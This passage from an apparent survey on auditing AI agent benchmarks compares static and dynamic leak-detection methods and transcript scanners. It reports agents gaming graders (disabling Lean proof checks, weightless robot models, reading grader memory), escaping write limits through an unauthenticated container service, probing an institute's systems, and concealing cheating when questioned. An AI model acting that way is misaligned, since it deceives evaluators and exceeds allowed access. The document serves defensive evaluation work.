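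### Taint analysis

Security engineers use taint analysis to check whether untrusted input, such as text typed into a web form, can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database command. They tag the input and follow it through the program. Zheng and colleagues adapted the method for BenchShield, which uses four tags: protected information, agent control, failure, and stale state left by earlier runs.

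The telecom task, in which the agent groups billing records by customer, is a good illustration. Applied to it, BenchShield's rules work as follows:

1. Draw the graph. The items are the agent, the billing records, the correct groupings, the public copy of those groupings, the file the agent hands in, the grader and the score. The connections are the operations that the settings allow. For example, the agent can read the records and use the network, and the grader can read the submitted file.
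2. Attach the tags. The correct groupings and their public copy are protected information. Anything the agent writes is under agent control.
3. Follow the setup phase. The harness gives the agent the records but keeps the groupings out of its container, so no tag reaches a forbidden point.
4. Follow the agent phase. The network is open, so a connection leads from the public copy to the agent. The protected-information tag reaches the agent, which is forbidden, and the analysis reports the path.
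5. Follow the handoff. The submitted file may now carry both tags. The agent is allowed to hand in this file, so the step is legal, but the tags stay on it. The report can therefore show the whole route from the public copy to the score.
6. Follow the grading. The agent can influence the grader only through the permitted file. It can't write to the grader, the groupings or the score, so there is nothing more to report.

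The phases prevent false alarms. Many harnesses copy the tests into the agent's container only after the agent has stopped, so an analysis that ignored the order of events would wrongly conclude that the agent can read the tests.

The agent-control tag can also reveal a different kind of path. In another Terminal-Bench 3 task, an agent had to complete a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The grader rebuilt the proof in a separate environment, which should have been safe. But the agent had added a setting to its file that switched off a crucial part of the checking, so an invalid proof passed. The tag travels from the agent, through the permitted file, into the checker's settings. The agent never had access to the grader itself, so the finding points to the lack of limits on what the file may contain.

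BenchShield uses language models to help interpret a task's files. These models can add tags and connections to the graph but cannot remove any that the software found, so a model's mistake can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a path that the software found.

### BenchShield and BenchJack on the same tasks

Zheng and colleagues compared the two tools on tasks where agents had already cheated. Reviewers went through public records from three benchmarks and traced 419 episodes of cheating, link by link. Each tool then audited the task files five times, using the same language model and without access to the records. The comparison counted only links that were visible in the task files.

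| Benchmark | Tool | Complete chain found, five audits combined | Complete chain found, average audit | Exact channel named, five audits combined | Agreement between audits | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | BenchJack | 25% | 25% | 27% | 0.63 | $3.34 |
| SkillsBench | BenchShield | 88% | 73% | 67% | 0.94 | $2.15 |
| ClawsBench | BenchJack | 94% | 94% | 56% | 0.92 | $2.04 |
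| ClawsBench | BenchShield | 100% | 95% | 78% | 0.91 | $1.91 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | BenchJack | 23% | 19% | 16% | 0.93 | $5.91 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | BenchShield | 77% | 66% | 43% | 0.79 | $2.05 |

With five audits combined, BenchShield found 77–100% of the complete chains and BenchJack found 23–94%. Both did worse at naming the exact channel the agent had used, which someone repairing the task needs to know. The figures were 43–78% for BenchShield and 16–56% for BenchJack. A tool can apparently get credit for a chain by identifying the right kinds of link, such as protected information reaching the agent, without saying which file or website the information comes from.

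Most auditors will not run a tool five times. A single BenchShield audit of Terminal-Bench 3 identified the right channel in only 29% of cases on average. The costs are for one audit, so the combined result of five audits costs about $10 per task.

The agreement figure is the number of findings two audits share divided by the number that appear in either. A high value can be misleading. On Terminal-Bench 3, BenchJack was more consistent than BenchShield because it kept finding the same small set of problems.

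The gap between the tools warrants caution. BenchShield's developers ran the comparison, and some of them had helped create SkillsBench and ClawsBench. They switched off BenchJack's exploit stage, though that stage might have helped it identify exact channels, and they had to translate its findings into BenchShield's conditions. The adjudication was blind, but a finding such as "the agent has administrator rights" earned no credit unless it came with a path to the score. The 12 ClawsBench tasks are variations on one environment, which explains why both tools did so well there.

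More importantly, the comparison measures only how many known routes each tool found and gives no false-alarm rate for either. BenchShield reports more kinds of problem per task, and a tool that reports more will usually find more of the known routes. The results are good evidence that following paths uncovers routes that a fixed list of flaws misses, but they don't show how much time an auditor would spend on false alarms.

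### What static checks miss

Static checks can only examine what exists before the run. They can show that the network is open, but not which pages a search will return next month. They can also find grading code that turns a crash into a pass, but they can't show whether a particular submission will cause a crash.

Static methods cannot check files that the agent has not written yet. In one robotics task, the agent had to write a program that makes a two-legged robot walk, jump and run in a simulator. It used the permitted file but cheated by including a function that changed the robot's description so that its parts weighed almost nothing. Nearly any movement would then have satisfied the physics checks.

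Other flaws are in the platform that runs the benchmark. One SkillsBench task, based on the game Civilization VI, barred the agent from writing to the folder for graded answers. The agent discovered that the service managing its container accepted commands from inside the container without a password, and used the service to put its answer in the folder. The grader rejected the file, so the score stayed at zero. Reading the task's files could not have revealed this route, because the service was not part of the task. Every benchmark with the same platform settings has this weakness.

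Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran Auto Benchmark Audit on several benchmarks, both with and without access to run records (transcripts and test results). On average, the static version, which read only files, flagged 53% of the major problems that the tool found when it could also read the records. The static version was better at spotting leakage through the test suite, but contamination during a run appeared only in the records.

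Even a perfect static audit would not show whether any agent used the leak. On the telecom task, it would give the same warning whether an agent did the work or copied the answers.

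## Finding leaks in a run: dynamic methods

An auditor has to examine the runs to find out which agent in the telecom task copied the answers. In some dynamic methods, the auditor records a run or reads its transcript. In others, the auditor sets up a special run whose correct result they know in advance.

### Control agents

A control agent cannot do the task, so its score should be close to zero. The simplest control agent submits nothing. Others submit an empty answer in the right format, guess, or, in a reinforcement-learning environment, move at random. They all take little enough compute to run on every task.

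In the login task, a do-nothing agent leaves the fault in place and should fail both password tests. If it passes in a new container, the grader is faulty and may be counting a crash as a pass, for example. If it passes only right after another agent has succeeded, the reset has left the repaired program in place. The control is worth running in both situations.

A guessing agent needs more runs to expose a fault. Mohl and colleagues found a task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 whose answer is a single digit, so a guess passes one time in ten. It takes 29 guesses to have a 95% chance of at least one pass, because the chance that all 29 fail is 0.9²⁹, or just under 0.05.

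Real agents sometimes guess answers themselves. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. CAISI reports that every model it checked for guessing tried to guess a flag at least once, and that no guess succeeded. This is good evidence that guessing does not inflate Cybench scores.

A control can also pass a task without any leak. In tau-bench Airline, the agent should refuse some requests and leave the database unchanged, so a control that changes nothing may pass some of these tasks. The auditor should check which tasks the control passed and publish its score beside the real agents' scores.

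These controls don't look for leaks, which is their main weakness. A do-nothing agent scores zero on the login task even if the git history contains the fix, because it never opens the history. A scripted attacker like Atinafu and Cohen's can look for leaks, but only through the routes its author thought of.

### Planted markers and impossible tasks

A planted marker is a distinctive piece of false information in a place the agent should not use. For the login task, an auditor could add a fake later version to the git history, in which the repair contains a function with a random twelve-letter name. If that name appears in the agent's submission, the agent copied from the history, because it had practically no chance of inventing the name. The auditor can also see which route the agent took by using a different name in each hiding place. If the names change with each run, finding one from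 an earlier run shows that something survived the reset.

If a marker appears only in the transcript, the agent saw the fake version but may not have used it. If the marker appears nowhere, the agent may have ignored the fake version, rewritten the code without the marker or never come across it.

The last possibility is easy to mistake for good behaviour. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark where agents build other agents, tests how agents respond when a simulated customer pressures them, for example by telling them to skip testing. Of 40 planned pressures, nine never occurred and seven came too late for the agent to respond. Srivastava and colleagues left these 16 out, and the agents resisted 12 of the other 24. Counting the 16 as passes would have raised the resistance rate from 50% to 70%.

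Planting a leak is also a way to test a detector. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that checks for contamination by comparing a model's results on the original questions with its results on reworded ones. To test the audit, the researchers deliberately trained models on test questions. Their first attempt with ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, failed because the planted text did not match the text the scorer uses. Instead of having the model write an answer, the scorer ranks the options by the probability the model assigns to each one as a continuation of the question.

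A second planted leak did inflate the model's score, by 49 points, but the audit detected none of the inflation. The reworded questions kept the same answer options, so a model that had memorised the right option could do equally well on both versions. An auditor who plants a marker should therefore use a scripted agent to check that copying the marker would affect the score and that the detector would flag the copying.

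Impossible tasks, such as those in ImpossibleBench, need no marker because a model can pass them only by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity task that the institute had accidentally made impossible by misconfiguring it. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. Such a case shows what a persistent model may try, but it is a poor guide to how often models cheat when an honest solution exists.

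### Recording the run from outside the agent

A transcript shows what the agent tried, but often not what the grader did with the result. In the Lean task described earlier, the agent that switched off part of the proof checking had also tried to alter some stored build files. The transcript shows both attempts, but an auditor needs records from the harness to establish that only the change to the proof checking reached the grader.

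Zheng and colleagues built such records into BenchShield. During a run, it logs which protected facts become visible to the agent, what the agent changes, which files pass to the grader and where the score comes from. Language models then examine the parts that need interpretation, such as whether a downloaded file contained answers. Each run receives one of four verdicts:

- Checked: the run stayed within the rules.
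- VectorExposed: a leak path exists, but there is no evidence that the agent took it.
- AgentViolation: the agent attempted or used a forbidden path.
- Inconclusive: the evidence is missing or contradictory.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 60 tasks and planned three runs for each. The first used the benchmark's own reference solution. In the second, a live agent was guided towards an honest solution while the leak stayed open. The third replayed a recorded exploit. They could not carry out 36 of the 180 planned runs, which left 144.

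| Kind of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent, leak open | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 runs and was right about 121 of them, or 96%. Counting its 18 abstentions as failures lowers its accuracy to 84%. The reference solutions were easier to judge than the 110 runs where a leak was open and the tool had to decide whether the agent had used it. It judged 79% of those 110 runs correctly and abstained on 16%.

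No exploit passed as clean, which is the most reassuring result for someone who relies on a Checked verdict. But the exploits were recordings of known cases, and new ones could be harder to recognise. Three of the 40 verdicts on honest agents (7.5%) were false accusations, which is more worrying for someone who wants to disqualify a run.

#### The 36% comparison

Zheng and colleagues also gave a language model only the task, the transcript and the result, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The model was right 36% of the time. This figure comes from a separate sample of 40 transcripts and a simpler yes-or-no question, so the difference between 36% and 96% is not an exact measure of how much the extra records help.

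The 36% is strange because it is below the 50% expected from guessing. The model missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, so reversing its answers would have improved them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that transcripts contain too little information for reliable detection, but that alone should produce results near 50%. With only 40 transcripts, bad luck may explain part of the shortfall. The model may also have defined cheating differently from the people who labelled the runs.

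#### What the recorder misses

In one task, the agent had to write a program that decides whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. The program it submitted hard-coded the practice examples and, when the grader ran it, searched the grader's running code for the expected verdict. The records showed only permitted file edits, because this search happened after the agent had stopped working. BenchShield caught the case only because a language model read the submitted program and its edit history.

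An agent's edit history can help show whether an exploit was deliberate. The agent that made the walking robot nearly weightless had gone back to correct a file path so that its code would find the robot's description during grading, which is hard to see as an accident.

The auditor's recording method also requires tasks to run on a platform called BenchFlow, and the recorder misses some kinds of network traffic. The part of the analysis that uses no language model takes less than two minutes, and the full analysis costs $5–10 per run.

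#### When agents start to cheat

In the 419 episodes of cheating that Zheng and colleagues traced, the median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. An auditor who reads only the opening of a transcript and the final answer would therefore miss most of the evidence.

The figure depends on what counts as a start. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI security company Dreadnode, put the median at 42% for agents working on Cybench without a warning against cheating. It counted a web search for a published solution as cheating, whereas Zheng and colleagues recorded early scouting separately. It found no strong pattern in the timing, except that fewer agents began cheating in the last quarter.

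### Comparing state before and after a tool call

Agents act through tools, and a tool may do more or less than its description states. An auditor can treat the description as a contract and test it one call at a time:

1. Save the state of everything the tool might affect, such as files, database records and accounts.
2. Call the tool once, with the same permissions as the agent.
3. Save the state again and list every difference.
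4. Compare the differences and the tool's reply with its description and with the permission list.

For an airline agent, looking up a reservation should change nothing, and cancelling one should change only that reservation and its refund. If the cancellation also alters another customer's booking, the list of differences will include that change. The auditor should repeat the test with invalid requests, since a call that ends in an error may leave a change half finished.

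The absence of an expected change can also reveal a fault. Comparing the state before and after one call to the customer's tools would have exposed the fault in the τ²-bench regrading program before it lowered any scores.

The comparison covers only what the auditor saved, so it doesn't show changes on someone else's server. It also doesn't show delayed changes if the auditor looks too early. To catch delayed writes like those in Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, the auditor should wait for unfinished operations to complete and then compare again.

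Reading leaves no difference, so a lookup tool that returns a hidden answer would pass the test unless the auditor also examined its output. One way to examine it is to replace the protected facts with different ones and repeat the call, as in the noninterference test.

Testing one call at a time also misses collisions between agents, like those in Avalon-M1's environments. To find them, the auditor has to make two calls at once.

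### Scanning transcripts

Transcript scanning is probably so common because it needs no special run and works on old records. The simplest form is a keyword search. Before any scored run of AppSci-Bench, Srivastava and colleagues search the files, model calls and event logs from a trial run for signs that the agent had access to test material. The search produced 348 hits across seven tasks, but people read them all and found no real leak. The search had matched the phrase "ground truth", which the agents used for test cases they had invented.

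Srivastava and colleagues deliberately made the search oversensitive to avoid missing leaks, so false alarms were likely. The result still doesn't prove that the tasks were clean, because the search would have missed a leak that used none of the expected words.

Language models can take context into account. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a scanner that gives several models the transcript, the score, a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark and information about the intended solution. Each model points to the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. Without information about the intended solution, a reviewer may not recognise that the agent has copied the answer.

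Models can miss evidence in long transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and their transcripts averaged about 111. To find candidates the model had missed, they added a keyword search for things like the names of hacking competitions and commands that open a flag file. The model then reconsidered any disagreements in context, which removed many of the search's false alarms, and a person settled the remaining cases.

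When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often they had not mentioned the cheating in their visible reasoning either. A scanner should therefore examine the agent's actions as well as its explanations.

#### How accurate are the scanners?

Mohl and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 check each transcript for four faults: access to the answer, broken tools, unclear answer formats and answers that are easy to guess. The models used the same 0-to-3 scale as in the D-Tale run, and a score of 2 or more, meaning a clear violation, counted as a flag.

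Real violations were scarce, so Mohl and colleagues created artificial ones to develop the scanners' instructions. They then finalized the instructions and tested the scanners on new transcripts with no artificial violations. In the test for access to the answer, the models scanned 1,081 transcripts and people graded 333 of them. The graded set contained more flagged transcripts than a random sample would, so Mohl and colleagues weighted the results to correct for this.

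On this fault, GPT-5.4 flagged 70% of the real violations (a sensitivity of 0.70) and correctly passed 84% of the clean transcripts (a specificity of 0.84). Suppose an auditor scans 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a leak. GPT-5.4 would flag 0.70 × 100 = 70 of the leaks, but also 0.16 × 900 = 144 clean transcripts, so about two thirds of its flags would be false.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Leaks flagged | False flags | Flags that are real |
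|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 70 | 144 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 42 | 45 | 48% |
| Flag if either model does | 0.75 | 0.80 | 75 | 180 | 29% |
| Average of both scores, rounded down | 0.39 | 0.96 | 39 | 36 | 52% |

GPT-5.4 is the better scanner if people will read every flagged transcript, because they would read 214 transcripts instead of 1,000 and miss only 30 leaks. None of the four options is good enough to disqualify runs without human review.

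The problem is worse when leaks are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 transcripts contained a leak, GPT-5.4 would flag 7 of them along with about 158 clean ones, and 96% of its flags would be false. A raw flag rate is therefore a bad estimate of how common leakage is.

These accuracy figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity runs from 0.58 to 0.84. The graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have led them to agree with it more often and made the scanners seem more accurate. Accuracy also varied between benchmarks, with many false flags on CVE-Bench.

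#### How many transcripts are enough?

An auditor who finds no violations in a sample of N transcripts may want to conclude that violations are rare. Let p be the share of transcripts with a violation and s the grader's sensitivity.

1. The chance that a given transcript contains a violation and the grader catches it is ps.
2. The chance that the grader finds nothing in N independent transcripts is (1 − ps)^N.
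3. To rule out a violation rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05. That gives N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ps).

If 5% of transcripts contain a violation, a person who catches 80% of violations has a 4% chance of finding one in any given transcript. To have at least a 95% chance of catching one or more, that person must read N transcripts, where (1 − 0.04)^N ≤ 0.05, which gives 74. A scanner that catches 50% of violations would need 119 transcripts, and a perfect grader would need 59. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 75 for the person and 120 for the scanner.

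The calculation for scanners requires a sample with no violations found, so someone has to read whatever the scanner flags. In 120 clean transcripts, a scanner with GPT-5.4's specificity would raise about 19 false flags. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of the real violations among the flags, overall sensitivity drops from 50% to 40%, and the sample has to grow to 149.

The transcripts must also be independent. Twelve attempts at each of ten tasks provide far less information about the benchmark than 120 independent transcripts, since a leak in one task may show up in all twelve attempts or in none. The result applies only to the model that produced the transcripts.

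Ruling out a lower rate takes many more transcripts. The scanner with 50% sensitivity needs 598 to rule out a rate of 1%. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. If 0.3% of runs contain a successful cheat, as in CAISI's own Cybench figure, a random sample of 100 runs has a 74% chance of containing none.

### Why estimates for cyber tasks differ so much

Published estimates of cheating on Cybench range from 0.3% to 37.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues describe cheating as an order of magnitude more common than earlier work suggested, but the studies count different things. The table also includes AISI's tests, which use its own hacking challenges. The Meerkat figure is from an April 2026 audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, as reported by Kouremetis and colleagues.

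| Audit | What counts | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes due to cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Passes by finding public solutions or overwriting tests | Passes | 3.4% (16 of 464) |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no warning | Passes with any sign of cheating | Passes | 37.1% (78 of 210) |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no warning | Passes with any sign of cheating | All runs | 15.4% (78 of 506) |
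| Kouremetis and colleagues, no warning | Any attempt to cheat | All runs | 33.0% (167 of 506) |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, severe warning | Passes with any sign of cheating | Passes | 5.9% (11 of 185) |
| AISI, four of the models tested | Any attempt to cheat | All runs | 9.1–14.1% |

Part of the gap comes from different denominators. CAISI divided by all runs, including failures. Calculated the same way, Dreadnode's figure is 15.4%, still about fifty times CAISI's.

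The models and their tools explain more of the difference between the two results. CAISI searched old records, many of them from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. It found only four successful cheats, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, the more recent and capable of the models it examined. CAISI's agents had to reach the web through general programming tools, while Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 newer models a ready-made search tool. Of their 167 runs with cheating, 161 involved a web search. They also used only Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty tasks, while CAISI used 40 tasks.

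The 37.1% rate applies only to runs without a warning. A standard instruction to solve the challenge legitimately reduced it to 14.7%, and a severe one that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced it to 5.9%. Across all three conditions, 119 of 599 passes (20%) showed signs of cheating. Searches in the runs without a warning still count as cheating under NIST's definition, which is based on the evaluator's intent, but they are weaker evidence that a model will break a rule, because nobody had told the agents not to search.

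The audits also differed in depth and in what they counted. Kouremetis and colleagues checked all 1,518 of their transcripts in four stages. They counted a search as cheating if the query named the challenge or the competition, whether or not it led to a solution. The Meerkat audit counted only confirmed cases. Hamin and Edelman label CAISI's 0.3% a lower bound, and CAISI's scanner may have missed some cases.

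A pass that shows signs of cheating therefore did not always depend on cheating. Without a warning, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks, 11 of them with signs of cheating. With the standard warning it passed 20, none with such signs, so it could apparently solve most of those 11 honestly. Only two of GPT-5.4's ten passes without a warning were clean, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as a fivefold inflation of its score. With the standard warning, nine of its eleven passes were clean. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can shift a model's result by about four tasks. That is too little to explain GPT-5.4's rise from two clean passes to nine, so its clean passes without a warning were a poor measure of its ability.

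AISI's study is a closer comparison because it also counted attempts and included some of the same models. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model completed 475 runs. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. In the Dreadnode study, GPT-5.4's rate was 56.5% without a warning and 8.7% with the severe warning, while Claude Opus 4.7's was 43.5% without and 4.3% with. AISI's figures lie between these, which makes sense because its tasks come with rules that limit the permitted solutions. The wording of the instructions changed these models' measured rates by a factor of six to ten, which is more than the difference between the models.

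## Which method suits which type of leakage

In the Dreadnode study, warnings sharply reduced cheating even though the agents kept their search tool. A static check would therefore have given the same result with or without the warnings, while the result of a dynamic check depends on the agent and its instructions.

### How long a clean result lasts

A static check can report a path that no agent has ever taken. It also raises false alarms, because it has to cover everything the permissions allow, including routes too awkward for any agent to try. Zheng and colleagues accept these false alarms in BenchShield. Their static analysis deliberately covers more paths than any one run could take, and the records of a run then show which paths the agent used.

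Dynamic checks have the opposite weakness. A record of an agent opening the fix and submitting a copy of it leaves little doubt about the leak. But Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, object that monitoring can reveal a flaw only after an agent has exploited it. If no agent in the sample did so, the auditor learns little about whether the next one will. In Jain's audit of SWE-bench Pro, closing the leaks barely changed Claude Opus 4.6's score but lowered the newer Opus 4.8 Max's score by many points. An auditor who had tested only the older model would have concluded that the leaks hardly mattered.

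A clean dynamic result may no longer hold when someone tests a stronger model or rewrites the prompt. A clean static result, if the check was thorough, applies to every model until the package changes. The package includes the task files, software versions, platform settings and network rules. An auditor should record the model, prompt and date with a dynamic result, and the exact package version with a static one. Auditors should also keep the full records of each run, because BenchShield can apply improved rules to an old run without running the agent again.

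### The same choice in computer security

Security researchers have compared static and dynamic methods since the 1970s. They label each variable in a program as secret or public and ask whether a secret value can influence a public one. A static analysis examines the whole program before it runs, while a dynamic monitor tracks the program as it runs and can stop it before a forbidden step. *From dynamic to static and back*, by Sabelfeld and Russo, describes the usual objection to monitors, which is that a monitor observes only one path and misses what would have happened on the others.

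Suppose a program sets a public variable to 1 if a secret is 1 and otherwise does nothing. When the secret is 0, a monitor has no assignment to block, but anyone who sees the unchanged variable can work out the secret. Sabelfeld and Russo show that the monitor can prevent this by stopping the program when the secret is 1. An observer can then learn only whether the program finished, a kind of leak that standard static analyses also ignore. For a simple programming language, they prove that such a monitor gives the same guarantee as a standard static analysis and accepts more programs, such as those with a forbidden step that can never run.

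This guarantee holds only if the monitor can stop the program. BenchShield can block a forbidden step before grading, but someone who scans transcripts afterwards cannot, so the theorem does not cover transcript scanning alone.

The comparison also changes if a variable's label can change while the program runs. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, give this example, in which the secret is 0 or 1:

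1. Set "public" to 1 and "temp" to 0.
2. If the secret is 1, set "temp" to 1.
3. If "temp" is not 1, set "public" to 0.

The final value of "public" equals the secret. A simple monitor labels a variable secret when the program writes to it in a step that depends on a secret. If the secret is 1, "temp" gets the secret label in step 2, but the program then skips the write in step 3. If the secret is 0, the program skips the write in step 2, so "temp" keeps its public label and the monitor allows the write in step 3. The monitor raises no alarm in either case. A static analysis checks both branches and rejects the program.

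Russo and Sabelfeld prove that this problem is general. A purely dynamic monitor ignores later code and branches the program does not take. No such monitor can be secure and also let through, unchanged, every program that a standard static analysis of this kind approves. A monitor that also uses some static analysis can be secure and accept more programs than the standard analysis does.

A harness can leak in the same way. Suppose it creates a file named "retry" whenever a hidden test fails. If the test passes, no file appears, and the log shows no hidden information reaching the agent. But an agent that knows the rule can tell from the missing file that the test passed. An auditor can find this leak by reading the harness code, which shows both branches.

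These theorems concern small programs whose code is known in advance, whereas an agent writes much of its code during the run. They are a good reason to combine the methods, but they cannot show which auditing tool is better.

### Matching the check to the leak

| Leak | Best static check | Best dynamic check | Static check misses | Dynamic check misses | Run first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Compare task dates with the model's release date | Compare scores on old tasks and on new or altered ones | What the training data contained | Small effects, and differences in difficulty | Dynamic, unless every task is newer than the model |
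| Selection on test scores | Read the development records and count the versions tried | Rerun the chosen version on unused tasks | Trials nobody recorded | Small effects | Static |
| Temporal leakage | Compare the dates of questions, data and model | Record what each search returns | Old pages with later additions | Outcomes the model remembers | Static, then dynamic if the agent can search |
| Stored answers | Search the files and history, and check who can read them | Plant a false answer and see whether the agent copies it | Answers computed during the run | Places this agent did not look | Static |
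| Answers on the web | List the sites the agent can reach | Record the pages it opens and compare them with the answers | What those pages contain | Pages another agent would find | Dynamic, unless the network is closed |
| Grader feedback | Search the messages for answers and count the permitted submissions | Rerun without the feedback | Messages written during the run | Whether the feedback gave answers or fair help | Static |
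| Grader tampering | Trace everything the agent can write that affects the score | Regrade the submitted work in a clean environment | Files the agent has not written yet | Tampering inside the submission | Static |
| Interference between cases | Look for files and services that test cases share | Regrade each case in its own environment | Whether sharing changes any result | Interference that other submissions would cause | Dynamic |
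| Failed resets | Compare the reset script with everything an agent can change | Leave a marker in one run and look for it in the next | Changes that arrive late | Places without a marker | Dynamic |

A stored answer exists before the agent starts, so a file scan can find it whether or not any agent would open the file. Planting a false answer takes more work and tests only the agent in that run. This method is most useful after a scan has found an answer the agent can access, when the auditor wants to know whether the agent relies on it.

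The permissions that allow grader tampering are also visible in advance. Mohl and colleagues point out that transcript scanners cannot detect flaws in the scoring code or test environment that don't show up in the transcript. Regrading the work in a clean environment is a better dynamic check. If an agent passed by writing a false results file, its work will fail when regraded. But if the trick is inside the submission, as with the proof that switched off part of the Lean checker, the work will pass both times, so someone has to read the submission.

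Reading the harness code suits leakage through grader feedback, because the code usually contains the feedback messages and the limit on submissions. Rerunning the evaluation without feedback gives a less clear result, because a helpful error message also improves an honest agent's score.

For answers found on the web, the order is reversed, and the auditor has to start with what the agent actually opened. The package shows only that the network is open, and a page with the answer may appear after the audit. If the network is closed, a static check is enough, provided that a scripted attempt to open a page confirms that the block works.

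An auditor needs two runs to detect a reset failure, because the test compares what one run leaves with what the next run finds. The reset script can look complete and still run too early, as in Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment. One scripted agent can leave a marker and another can look for it, so the test takes almost no compute.

The choice is less clear for interference between test cases. A static check can easily find shared files, but it would flag a large share of benchmarks because so many harnesses run several tests in one container. Regrading saved submissions with each case in a separate environment shows whether the sharing changed any result, and it needs no new agent runs. Some differences will come from tests that are meant to build on each other.

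An auditor cannot detect contamination by inspecting the package, which is the same whether or not the model memorised the fixes. The transcript often does not reveal it either, because a remembered fix can look like a quick, competent one. The auditor therefore needs tasks the model cannot have memorised. Rewording existing tasks may not be enough, as the *CleanScore* audit showed. For a coding task, the auditor can change the required behaviour so that the published fix fails.

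New tasks also reveal selection on test scores, so a lower score on them could come from either selection or contamination. To tell which, the auditor can run the same model in a simple scaffold that nobody tuned on the old tasks. If the score with this scaffold drops just as much, contamination is the more likely cause.

Comparing dates takes very little effort and should be the first check for temporal leakage. If a forecasting agent has a search tool, evaluators also need a record of its search results, because date filters are unreliable. Remembered outcomes are a form of contamination, so evaluators need questions that were settled after the model's release.

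### Two tools that use both kinds of evidence

Tu and colleagues tested whether run records help BenchGuard, their tool for auditing benchmarks with language models. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, they first gave each model only the task files, then added the program an agent had written, its result and the evaluation log. Claude Opus 4.6's recall, the share of known defects it identified exactly, rose from 83.3% to 91.7%.

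There were only 12 known defects, so this is a rise from 10 to 11. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more, from 7 to 10, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 7. Tu and colleagues' own audits had found all 12 defects, and the benchmark's creators had confirmed them, so any defects those audits missed do not lower the tool's score.

On BIXBench, the biology benchmark with 24 expert corrections, the added evidence was only a summary of each run, and the results were mixed. Opus 4.6 fell from 13 exact matches to 8, while Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 11 to 16. All five models together went from 20 to 21. Mohl and colleagues think this suggests that detailed records matter. That is plausible, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways, and Tu and colleagues did not compare summaries with fuller records on the same tasks.

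Auto Benchmark Audit offers a larger comparison. Wang and colleagues, a different team from BenchJack's, audited all 168 benchmarks statically and repeated the audit on eight of them with run records. With the records, the tool reported major problems in a further 8.5% of tasks on average. Seeing an agent fail could lead an auditor to blame the task, so Wang and colleagues checked the flagged tasks and found that the agent had passed many of them.

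The static audit's share of the major problems found with records varied widely between benchmarks, from 29% to 63%.

More evidence is of limited use for finding leaks if the auditor isn't instructed to look for them, as the tool's results on Terminal-Bench 2 illustrate. The benchmark's maintainers had independently fixed 21 faults, and the audit with run records identified 14 of them exactly. One that it missed completely was a leak in a task called fix-git, where installation files left in the container made cheating possible. The tool had access to both the task files and the run records, but it was instructed to judge whether a competent developer could pass using only the task description, and a leftover answer does not make a task unfair in that sense.

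Such defects can be hard to see. Tu and colleagues had the same team of five models audit ScienceAgentBench, and only one of the 12 defects, labelled test data contamination, sounds like leakage. Opus 4.6 was the only model to identify it, even when the models had the agents' programs.

### An audit plan for 200 coding tasks

Suppose an auditor has to check a benchmark of 200 coding tasks and a new agent's score on it. After writing the permission list, the auditor runs a do-nothing agent and the two-run reset test, neither of which needs a language model. Next, the auditor does a static audit and repairs any obvious leaks before paying for the new agent's runs. The agent then attempts each task once while the harness records what happens, and people review the suspicious runs.

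As a rough guide for budgeting, BenchShield's static audit cost Zheng and colleagues about $2 per task, and its full analysis cost $5–10 per run. Most of those runs replayed recorded actions or a reference solution, so a live agent on long tasks could cost more.

The amount of human review depends on what the tools find. Suppose the static audit reports open paths in 100 tasks that the auditor cannot close, and the agent uses them in 20. If BenchShield performs as it did in Zheng and colleagues' test:

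- Of the 20 runs that used a leak, it accuses about 17 and cannot decide on about 3.
- Of the 80 honest runs with an open path, it wrongly accuses about 5 and cannot decide on 16.
- It clears the other 100 runs.

People then have about 40 runs to read, which takes 20 hours at half an hour each. The static findings, many of which will share a cause, take another eight hours, for a total of 28. The hours and the $60 rate below are assumptions.

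| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent and reset test | Scripts only | Close to zero |
| Static audit | 200 × $2 | $400 |
| Recorded runs | 200 × $5–10 | $1,000–2,000 |
| Human review | 28 × $60 | $1,680 |
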